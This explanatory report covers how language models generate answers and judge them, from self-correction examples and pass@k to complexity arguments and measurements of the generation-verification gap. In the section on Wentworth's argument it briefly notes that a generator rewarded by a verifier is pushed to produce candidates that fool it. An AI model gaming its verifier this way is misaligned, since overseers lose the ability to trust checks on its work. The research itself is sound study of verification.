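# Generating an answer and judging it: two capabilities of language models, and the generate, judge and revise loop

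## What it means to generate, judge and revise an answer

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. People use these models to solve mathematics problems, write software and answer factual questions. They also use them to mark such work, by giving the model a question and a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is right. Many systems combine the two uses, with one call to a model to produce an answer, another to look for faults in it and a third to rewrite it. How well such a system works depends a good deal on how well models judge compared with how well they answer, and a model that is good at one is not always good at the other.

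### One set of weights, two prompts

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a compact account of the mechanism. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which then stay fixed. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the step. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model draws a token other than the most likely one. If the only two candidate tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, the model draws the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 88% of the time at 0.5. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same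 question differently on different runs.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write it as p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|y₁, x) × …, where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer y. Every factor depends on x, so the same weights give a different distribution when x asks the model to solve a problem than when x contains the problem, a proposed solution and the question "is this solution correct?"

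The formula doesn't require the two distributions to agree. A model might put 70% of its probability on a wrong answer when the prompt asks for a solution, then put 80% on the word "incorrect" when asked to judge that answer. It might also solve a problem correctly and then reject its solution. Finding out how often either happens requires measurement.

### A problem about gift bags

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces in full a short example with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model has to work out how much Christina will spend on gift bags for a party. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter will not come. Each bag costs $2. The correct answer is $24, for 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags.

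GPT-3.5 first subtracted a quarter of the 16 guests, leaving 12, and then multiplied by 0.75, so it applied the same reduction twice and got 9 bags for $18. It was then asked to "review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". It identified the figure of 0.75 bags per guest as the mistake and recalculated 16 × 3/4 = 12 bags at $2 each. This diagnosis is slightly wrong, because the problem does give that figure and the error was using it after the subtraction. But it identifies the right step, and the new calculation applies the reduction only once. When a final prompt asked for an improved answer based on the problems found, the model returned $24.

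The call that produced $18 is the *generator*, and $18 with its working is a *candidate*, an answer that the system has produced but not yet accepted. The reviewing call is the *verifier*, and the rewriting call is the *reviser*. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls these stages initial response generation, feedback and refinement. Here one model did all three jobs, but the verifier can also be a second model, a scorer trained for the purpose, a suite of software tests or a program that checks formal proofs. The *ground truth* is whether a candidate is actually correct. Huang and colleagues knew that $18 was wrong because the problem comes from a test set with an answer key, which GPT-3.5 did not have.

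The same procedure can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In another of their cases, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75. The same review prompt then asked it to find problems with its answer, and it reported one that did not exist. It multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15, the number of four-packs, instead of 30, the number of days. It changed its answer to $37.50 and kept it.

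### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

In the simplest case, a verifier reads a problem and a candidate answer and returns 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. The verifier can make a mistake by accepting a wrong candidate or by rejecting a correct one, as in the yogurt case. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct candidates it rejects.

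Suppose a generator produces 100 candidates, of which 60 are correct, and the verifier accepts 54 of the correct ones and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The verifier's false rejection rate is 6 in 60, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. Of the 64 accepted candidates, 54 are correct, so keeping only those 64 raises accuracy from 60% to about 84%. This rise of about 24 points is the generation-verification gap.

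A single accuracy figure for the verifier would obscure most of this. A verifier that accepts everything gives the right verdict on 60 of the 100 candidates but adds nothing. Researchers therefore report the two error rates separately, though under several names. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use "false positive rate" for false acceptance and "false negative rate" for false rejection. Zhou and colleagues give the complements, the true negative rate and the true positive rate.

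### Written reasoning, and many candidates at once

GPT-3.5 wrote out its working, called a *chain of thought*, as well as the answer "$18". If a model is asked how many cars there are when 3 stand in a car park and 2 more arrive, it could answer only "5". With a chain of thought, it first states that there are 3 cars, that 2 arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that prompting alone can get sufficiently large models to produce such reasoning. The working also gives a verifier steps to inspect, rather than just a final number. The verifier can write its own chain of thought before its verdict, as the verifiers in both Lu and colleagues' and Zhou and colleagues' experiments do.

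Because the generator draws at random, a system can also run it several times on the same problem, and the runs can give different answers. Suppose five runs on the gift-bag problem end in $18, $24, $18, $32 and $18 (invented numbers). The system's final answer depends on how it chooses among them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The method returns the most frequent final answer, which here is $18 and is wrong. It does better than this example suggests because wrong answers tend to scatter. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) explains that there are many ways to answer a question incorrectly and usually very few ways to answer it correctly. With 40 samples per problem, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on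 GSM8K, the collection of school word problems that includes the ones about Christina and Terry. The method needs no verifier, but it does need answers that can be counted as the same or different, so it does not suit essays.

*Best-of-N* scores each of N candidates with a verifier and returns the one with the highest score. If the five scores are 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, the system returns $24 even though only one run in five reached it. The verifier can override the majority in this way whether the majority is right or wrong. A single bad score can also change the result. If the verifier mistakenly gives the last $18 a score of 0.9, the system returns $18.

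*Pass@k* is a measurement and not a way of choosing. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. The gift-bag problem counts as solved at k = 5, since $24 is on the list, whatever a system would have returned. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n candidates for a problem, at least as many as k, and counting the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is then

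1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k candidates that contain no correct one. With four candidates of which one is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a larger case, 50 correct candidates out of 200: pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 about 0.94 (the formula, worked through, gives 0.948).

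Repeated sampling can raise this number considerably. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, on 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, each sample had only a 0.005 chance of success, which still gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 samples.

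But a user wants one program, not a hundred to choose from. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best candidate. With a further-trained version of Codex, the oracle's pick from 100 samples was correct on 77.5% of the problems. Picking the program to which the model gave the highest average token probability solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single sample. So for a third of the problems, the model had generated a correct program but this crude method failed to pick it. A better judge could find the correct program for some of those problems.

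### Why not the right answer at once?

Huang and colleagues begin by asking why a model that can correct its answer would not give the correct one in the first place. Their question concerns *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside feedback. When a test suite or a human reports an error, the model can do better on its second attempt because it has information it lacked on the first.

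Chance explains some cases, since a model that answers correctly 80% of the time will still sometimes give a wrong answer first. But a fresh attempt would do as well as a review in those cases, so chance is no reason to add a verifier. Another explanation is that the second prompt contains the $18 solution. The model can then check whether the missing quarter was subtracted twice, which is a narrower question than the original. This explanation holds only if the narrower question is also easier for the model, which depends on the task.

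Huang and colleagues argue that if the first prompt is well written, the first response should already be the best one relative to that prompt, and that a request for criticism only adds text that may pull the model away from it. Their experiments with models from 2023 largely supported this. But the argument seems to have a gap, because it assumes that the answer a model is most likely to give is the best one it has. The same model might reject that answer on inspection, since the answers it is most likely to generate need not be the ones it would judge best.

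Newer models do much of their reviewing inside the first answer. Lu and colleagues searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, both of which have extra training in reasoning, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Counting phrases is a rough method, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Still, when a model already checks its work as it goes, there is less left for a separate review to find.

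### Three claims that need separate evidence

People discussing these systems often conflate three claims: that answering and judging are different tasks, that judging is easier, and that splitting them into stages gives better results.

We can safely say that generating an answer and judging it are different tasks for a model, since different prompts give different distributions, but this doesn't show which task a model does better. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesizes that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, whereas humans usually find generating harder. One of its tests of understanding is whether a model can pick the accurate answer from a set of candidates. The hypothesis compares models with humans of similar generative skill, so it does not strictly imply that models judge worse than they answer. But it does make it risky to assume that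 judging is easier than generating for models because it usually is for people.

Researchers often assume without argument that judging an answer is easier than generating one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes that a whole line of work on self-improvement and self-correction relies on this assumption implicitly. Kamoi and colleagues, who covered work up to May 2024, concluded that it held only for certain tasks on which checking is exceptionally easy. Comparing accuracy rates can also mislead. A coin flip gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right on average but cannot produce an answer such as $24, so a model that judges 70% of candidates correctly and solves 60% of problems has not obviously shown that it judges better.

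Easy judging is neither sufficient nor necessary for better results. A perfect verifier does not help on a problem for which the generator never produces a correct candidate, while a mediocre verifier can still be useful. The earlier generator produced 60 correct candidates in 100. A verifier that gives the right verdict only 60% of the time, on correct and wrong candidates alike, would accept 36 of the correct ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so 36 of the 52 accepted candidates, or 69%, would be correct. This is a gain of nine points, even though the verifier is no more accurate than the generator, but the filter also rejects 24 correct answers.

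Even if revision improves on the first answer, another method might do better still. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish whether a model can improve its own best first answer, alone or with outside information, from whether the final result beats other methods. Answering, reviewing and rewriting take three calls to a model, which could instead be used to generate three independent answers and take a vote. Many of the studies in their survey never compared self-correction with an alternative that strong.

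## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and when it is not

Much of the support for the belief that judging is easier than generating comes from computer science, where many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Other problems have solutions that are easier to find than to check. Theory gives some idea of when to expect a gap between generating and judging, and which will be easier, but it can't determine how well a particular language model will judge.

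### Searching for a route and checking one

A map shows six towns in two rows, with A, B and C above D, E and F. Seven roads join neighbouring towns: A–B, B–C, D–E, E–F, A–D, B–E and C–F. The task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. One proposed route is A, B, C, F, E, D and back to A. To check it, we confirm that every town appears once and look up six roads. All six exist, so the route is correct. Another proposal, A, B, E, F, C, D and back to A, fails because no road joins C and D.

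Finding a route takes more work. Six towns allow 60 different round trips, and a solver with no better method might have to try most of them. With 20 towns, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, but a check still needs only 20 look-ups. Cleverer algorithms avoid trying most of these trips, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every large map. Sudoku is similar. Checking a completed grid means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while filling it in can mean trying many numbers that don't fit. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme case. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

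Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is "does this map have a Hamiltonian cycle?", where the proof is the route itself. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof.

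*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a verifier can always be used as a generator, because a system can propose candidates and test each one. The gap between the two tasks is then the computation the search takes, and whether a computer can in general avoid that search is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists believe it can't (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved this. *The Future of Facts* overstates what is known when it cites the P versus NP distinction to claim that generating is "provably harder" than checking for many problems.

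Even if P ≠ NP were proved, we would learn little about how hard a particular puzzle is. The conjecture concerns worst cases and how their difficulty grows with size, so it could be true even if most maps are easy and only some large ones are hard. It also doesn't imply that a 9 × 9 Sudoku is hard, and ordinary software solves those almost instantly.

A more serious problem with applying the argument to language models is that a model might not run the efficient check. When asked whether a route is correct, the model computes probabilities for the next token as it always does, and nothing forces it to look up each road. It might answer "yes" because the route resembles correct ones. An easy check exists for Sudoku, but finding out whether models carry it out requires measurement, which the next section covers.

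*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the search argument to written reasoning by treating a solution as a chain of deductions. The generator has to find a chain that works as a whole, while the verifier only has to check that each step follows. If there are four plausible deductions at every step, a ten-step problem has about a million possible chains, but the verifier has only ten steps to check in any one of them.

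This is a good reason to expect a gap, but the verifier has to judge all ten links correctly. If it misjudged 5% of links, independently of one another, it would report a fault in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions. The argument also depends on the generator writing out the whole chain. If a solution jumps from the third step to the ninth, the verifier has to search for the missing steps itself.

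### Learning to judge without learning to generate

Judging may also be easier to learn than generating. *The Future of Facts* notes that in statistical learning, a boundary between categories is generally easier to learn than the full distribution of inputs and outputs. There are also fewer chances to make a mistake in a verdict, which can be a single choice between two tokens, than in an answer, where each further token could be wrong.

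A program may be able to recognise a paragraph of French just by looking for words such as "est" and "dans", whereas writing one requires vocabulary and grammar. But the same program would also accept ungrammatical French, so how hard checking is depends on which wrong answers the verifier has to reject. *The Future of Facts* makes this point by noting that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is.

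For some constructed problems, researchers can prove under cryptographic assumptions that learning to check answers is easier than learning to generate them. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) describes a class of yes/no rules for which algorithms can efficiently learn to classify examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from valid examples to generate new ones with the right distribution. The proof assumes that a certain kind of secure digital signature exists. Anyone can check that a digital signature is genuine, but seeing many signed messages doesn't enable anyone to forge a new one.

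Some results also point in the other direction. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) reviews work on generating strings from a distribution and on evaluating them, which here means computing how probable a given string is. For some distributions evaluation is efficient and researchers believe generation is hard, while for others no efficient evaluator exists. A string's probability is not the same as its correctness, so these results are only an analogy for checking answers, but they count against any general law that one ability comes before the other.

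Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, provide both a theorem and an experiment about language models in particular. A reward model is a model that scores answers. The usual, explicit kind adds a small output layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal representation of a question and answer into a number. The implicit kind has no extra layer and takes its score from the language model's own probabilities:

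r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained model assigns to answer y given prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is usually the probability it assigned before this training, and β is a positive constant. Raising an answer's score makes the model more likely to generate it, so it might seem that such a model must learn to generate correct answers in order to recognise them.

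A language model can reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones and still almost never generate a correct one. Razin and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 for implicit reward models, which score an answer by β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one. An implicit reward model can meet this standard even if training raises its total probability of generating a correct answer by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). Suppose δ equals β, and training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e, about 2.7, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. Every correct answer now scores exactly δ above every wrong one. But if the original model found a correct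 answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model does so fewer than three times in a billion.

This proves that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce one. To test that, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt described a graph (a map of points and connections) with at least one such cycle. The model learned from pairs of orderings of the points, only one of which formed a cycle. On new graphs, the implicit reward model ranked the correct ordering higher in 99.3% of pairs and the explicit one in 98.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers used the implicit model to generate cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for its training graphs.

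This is strong evidence that the abilities to judge and to generate can differ within one set of weights. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the model was specially trained on one synthetic task and only had to rank two orderings, whereas Theorem 1's condition covers every possible wrong answer. The paper's main finding, that implicit reward models relied heavily on the particular tokens in an answer, is also a warning about verifiers. Raising the score of one answer could leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. Implicit models generally did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, though not when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A verifier like this may have learned to separate answers by an easily learned feature other than correctness.

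### From errors in judging to errors in generating

If a model cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, it ought to generate some invalid ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into an inequality. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write err for the probability that the model generates an error. They then set the model a test with the question "is this valid?". Half the items are valid strings drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model counts as accepting a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong, then

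err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration and is unrelated to the margin above. It is the difference between how often strings generated by the model fall above the threshold and how often strings from the training distribution do.

The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. The first is accepting an error. Each error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts 10% of all errors, it must generate those errors more than 10% of the time. The second is rejecting a valid string because its probability is at or below the threshold. If such strings make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also puts 30% of its probability on strings at or below the threshold. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that 30%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors must account for the rest.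 The model therefore generates errors at least 40% minus |V|/|E| of the time. It gets only 20% of the test items wrong, because each kind of mistake can occur on just half of them.

With prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any one question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If the questions ask for a birthday in a fixed format, each has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 20% of the test items would then generate errors at least 39% of the time.

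Several assumptions limit what this result means for verifiers:

- The training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with realistic data, so this one probably does little harm.
- The miscalibration is small. They argue that this holds for a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, because otherwise a simple rescaling of its probabilities would improve its predictions. Further training can break it. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors at all, but it is badly calibrated.
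- The judge is a cut-off on the model's own probabilities. A prompt that asks the model for a verdict could do better or worse.
- The wrong items are random errors, whereas the verifier in a generate-and-judge system sees the errors that the generator actually makes.

The last two matter most here. A judge that applies a cut-off to the generator's own probabilities will tend to accept the wrong answers that the generator often produces, because those answers have a high probability. The factor of 2 also partly reflects different error rates from blind guessing, which fails half of a yes/no test but nearly all questions with hundreds of possible answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid outputs is "in some sense" harder than judging validity, and their inequality supports this, but it doesn't show that a model can find the faults in its own answers.

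### When the check is the harder part

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out a weakness in using the conjecture that P ≠ NP to argue that verification is generally easier than generation. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture supports only the much weaker claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is already easy.

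His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is easy, because a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. But verifying that a given program halts is uncomputable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer for every program. A verifier can run the program and wait, but a program that hasn't stopped after a week might still stop later.

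One objection in the replies to Wentworth's post is that the verifier doesn't have to accept cases that are difficult to check. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the verifier can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a more precise ruler. It can also reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. This strategy keeps the false acceptance rate low but makes the false rejection rate high. It works when the generator can easily produce a clearer candidate, but not when every correct answer is difficult to check.

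Another reply is that P and NP classify problems, not particular ways to prove an answer. For a fixed yes-or-no problem, if we can choose the form of the proof, verifying can't be harder than generating, because the verifier can ignore the proof and run the generator's algorithm itself. This is correct but less reassuring for a language model, because a verifier that solves the problem again with the same weights may repeat the generator's mistake.

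A further objection is that the generator in the halting example did not have to justify its answer. If it had to supply a proof that its program halts, the verifier would only have to check the proof. In another example from the thread, a generator can easily produce a number that is the product of two large primes, but anyone else would find this very hard to verify from the number alone. If the generator also supplies the primes, the check is quick. The designer of a system can often choose what the generator has to supply, so this objection has more practical use than the others.

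Some claims have no convenient proof. A single route proves that a map has a Hamiltonian cycle, but nobody knows a comparably short proof, for maps in general, that no such cycle exists. "This program has no security flaw" is a similar claim, because it covers every input that an attacker might try. One of Wentworth's critics concedes that an attacker can hide a flaw in a single place while the defender has to look everywhere, but adds that a correct claim that a flaw exists is usually easy to verify. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, likewise says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not good at finding all the bugs in a program, but that it is much easier to judge whether a bug that a model has pointed out is real.

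This suggests having one model search for flaws and another judge each reported flaw. That helps, but flaws may remain even when the reports stop. Wentworth also argues that verification becomes hard when someone is trying to defeat it, since a generator looking for candidates that fool the verifier won't offer ones with obvious flaws. Whether this applies to a language model depends on how it was trained, but a generator rewarded by a verifier is under at least some pressure to fool it.

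Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explains why alignment researchers care about the dispute. His best guess is that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. If so, people could safely delegate a lot of work. This is a stronger claim than saying that checking a solution is easier than finding one, because reviewing a million lines of code may be easier than writing them and still be too hard to do reliably.

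Single facts, such as a stranger's birthday, are difficult for a different reason, because the model can't work them out by reasoning. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of the share never seen, and the model can only guess at those. A verifier trained on the same data lacks those facts too. It may still recognise a fact that the generator has partly learned but fails to produce, and measurements of this come later in the report.

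### Generating without identifying the rule

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a setting in which generation is always possible but a task that sounds like judging is not. A language here is a set of strings. An adversary secretly picks an infinite language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that each eventually appears. The learner never sees a string labelled as wrong and gets no feedback.

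In 1967 Mark Gold proved that a learner in this position cannot, in general, eventually name the right language and stick to it. Dana Angluin later worked out the limited cases in which it can. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead required that, after some point, the learner produce only new strings that belong to the language. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

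A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers instead of strings. The list contains "all integers" and also "all integers from 0 upwards", "all integers from −1 upwards", and so on. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3… until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards", which it must do eventually, because that might be the truth. The adversary then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on forever. The true language is "all integers", and the learner never settles on it. Generating is still easy, because one more than the largest number shown so far is always a new member of the language, whichever language the adversary picked.

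This does not show that models generate better than they judge, because naming a language is a different problem from checking whether one string belongs to it. In the integer game, for example, a learner can answer "does −7 belong?" with "no" until −7 appears and "yes" afterwards. For any single number, this answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, although the method would make a poor verifier because it rejects every number it hasn't already seen. The generator also succeeds by never producing a negative number, a safe option that isn't available when a question has only one correct answer.

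In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study something closer to a verifier, a detector that must decide whether everything a generator produces belongs to the true language. They prove that with correct examples alone, this is possible for exactly the same lists of languages as Gold's problem, so it is usually impossible. If the detector also sees examples labelled as wrong, the task becomes possible for every countable list, because the detector only has to wait until one of those examples turns up among the generator's outputs. This result also concerns a whole set of outputs and allows unlimited time and data, so it doesn't show that judging one answer is hard. But it suggests that a verifier needs to learn from mistakes as well as from correct text.

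### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily its solutions can be verified. He calls this the verifier's law and gives five conditions for a task to be verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed.

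Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so benchmarks include few of the tasks that could test the law. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". Factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes, for example, meets the first four conditions, but nobody expects training to make a model good at it. The conditions are more useful for describing a good check than for predicting what AI can be trained to do. They also apply to any checking method, including test suites, so a task can meet all five even if a language model judges answers to it badly.

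A correct answer is usually easy to check when it carries evidence that the verifier can examine piece by piece, as Hamiltonian cycles and completed Sudoku grids do. The sum of two 900-digit numbers carries no such evidence, and Wei gives adding them as an example of a task where checking takes about as much work as solving. The gap in difficulty between generating and judging an answer can also depend on the direction of the problem. A hash function turns an input into a short code that is hard to reverse. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) suggests that the gap may be absent when computing a hash but large when finding an input that produces a given hash.

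The number of correct answers also matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that if a question has a unique answer, anyone who can generate it can also verify a candidate by comparing the two. If a question has many correct answers, the generator needs to find only one, while the verifier has to judge any candidate it is given, including borderline cases. This can make generation easier than verification, but only if the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is complicated. "Generate an odd number" has infinitely many correct responses, yet checking one only requires looking at its last digit.

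Outside information can make a difficult check easy. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a good set of test cases for a program. Someone has to prepare these in advance, but they can then be used to check every candidate answer. Without such information, checking can take far longer than writing, as with fact-checking every statement in an essay. For a claim such as "eat only bison and broccoli", the information may not exist yet, and finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years.

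Finally, the difficulty of checking depends on how much the verifier has to cover. Wei writes that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, although building it took engineers years. That is true if "working properly" means that photos load and messages arrive. If it also means that no stranger can read the messages, a layperson can't tell, and even a security team may not be sure.

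## How the gap between generating and judging is measured

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the generation-verification gap and measures it for 21 models on the school word problems of GSM8K. Further measurements use fewer models or other tasks, including Sudoku.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

Their definition is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

- f is the generator, which gives each possible answer y to a problem x a probability f(y|x).
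- g is the verifier. It can be the same model as f.
- J(f) is the average score of the generator's answers over all problems. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, J(f) is simply the generator's accuracy.
- û_g(x, y) is the verifier's score for answer y. It stands in for the true score, which the verifier doesn't know.
- w turns the verifier's score into a weight of zero or more.
- f[w(û_g)] is the generator's distribution after reweighting. Each answer's probability is multiplied by its weight, and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

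The simplest weight is 1 if the score reaches some threshold and 0 if it doesn't, which discards the answers that score below it. Another weight, exp(û_g/β), where β is a positive constant, keeps every answer but makes the highly scored ones more likely, as some training methods do. Most of the experiments used a threshold.

Song and colleagues illustrate the gap with a problem about Weng, who earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes. Three of the generator's five candidate answers are $10, which is correct. The other two use half an hour instead of 50 minutes, which gives $6, and one of them adds a $2 bonus that isn't in the problem to reach $8. The generator's accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the $10 answers and rejects the third, judging its first step to be wrong. It also rejects $6 but accepts $8, because the "bonus seems right". Two of the three accepted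 answers are correct, or 66.7%, and the gap is the difference between this and the generator's accuracy, 6.7 points.

For a filter like this, some algebra connects the gap to the verifier's two error rates. Let p be the generator's accuracy on a problem, a the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). The share of all candidates accepted is s = pa + (1 − p)b, and

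gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / s.

In the babysitting example, p is 0.6, a is 2/3, b is 1/2 and s is 0.6, so the gap is again 0.067. The gap is positive only if the verifier accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones. If the generator is always right or always wrong on a problem, p(1 − p) is zero, so the gap is zero however good the verifier is.

### Dividing by the room for improvement

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*. They divide the gap on each problem by the difference between 100% and the generator's accuracy, then average over problems. In the babysitting example that difference is 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

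The two measures can have opposite signs because the division comes before the averaging. Suppose a filter raises accuracy from 10% to 30% on one problem and lowers it from 90% to 80% on another. The average gap is plus 5 points. But the first problem contributes a relative gain of 22% and the second a relative loss of 100%, so the average relative gap is minus 39%. With one way of scoring answers, Qwen-1.5 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, had a gap of plus 0.70 points on GSM8K and a relative gap of minus 0.35%.

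### Measurements on models from 2023 and 2024

The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. All are now several generations old, and nearly all the experiments used base models, so the results are best read as history. For each problem, the researchers drew 128 candidates and asked for one verdict on each. They compared three kinds of verification:

- In multiple-choice verification, the model labels a candidate "Correct" or "Incorrect" with no reasoning. The score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of the two words.
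- In chain-of-thought verification, the model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then gives either a yes/no verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, the model compares candidates in pairs and the preferred one from each pair goes through to the next round.

The main finding was that with chain-of-thought scores, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in a straight line with the logarithm of that computation, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend. These are the GSM8K results for the Qwen-2 family, keeping candidates with a score of at least 8:

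| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

By the absolute gap, the 1.5B model gained the most from judging its own answers. By the relative gap, the 72B model did.

The trend was less regular elsewhere. With the same threshold, the relative gap was 5.5% for Qwen-1.5 7B and 6.9% for the smaller 4B model. With one form of multiple-choice verification, Qwen-2's relative gap fell from 19.9% at 7B to 13.1% at 72B. The researchers also tested versions of some models trained further to follow instructions, which are closer to what people use. Among these, the trend was absent in two of the three families, and the third had only three models.

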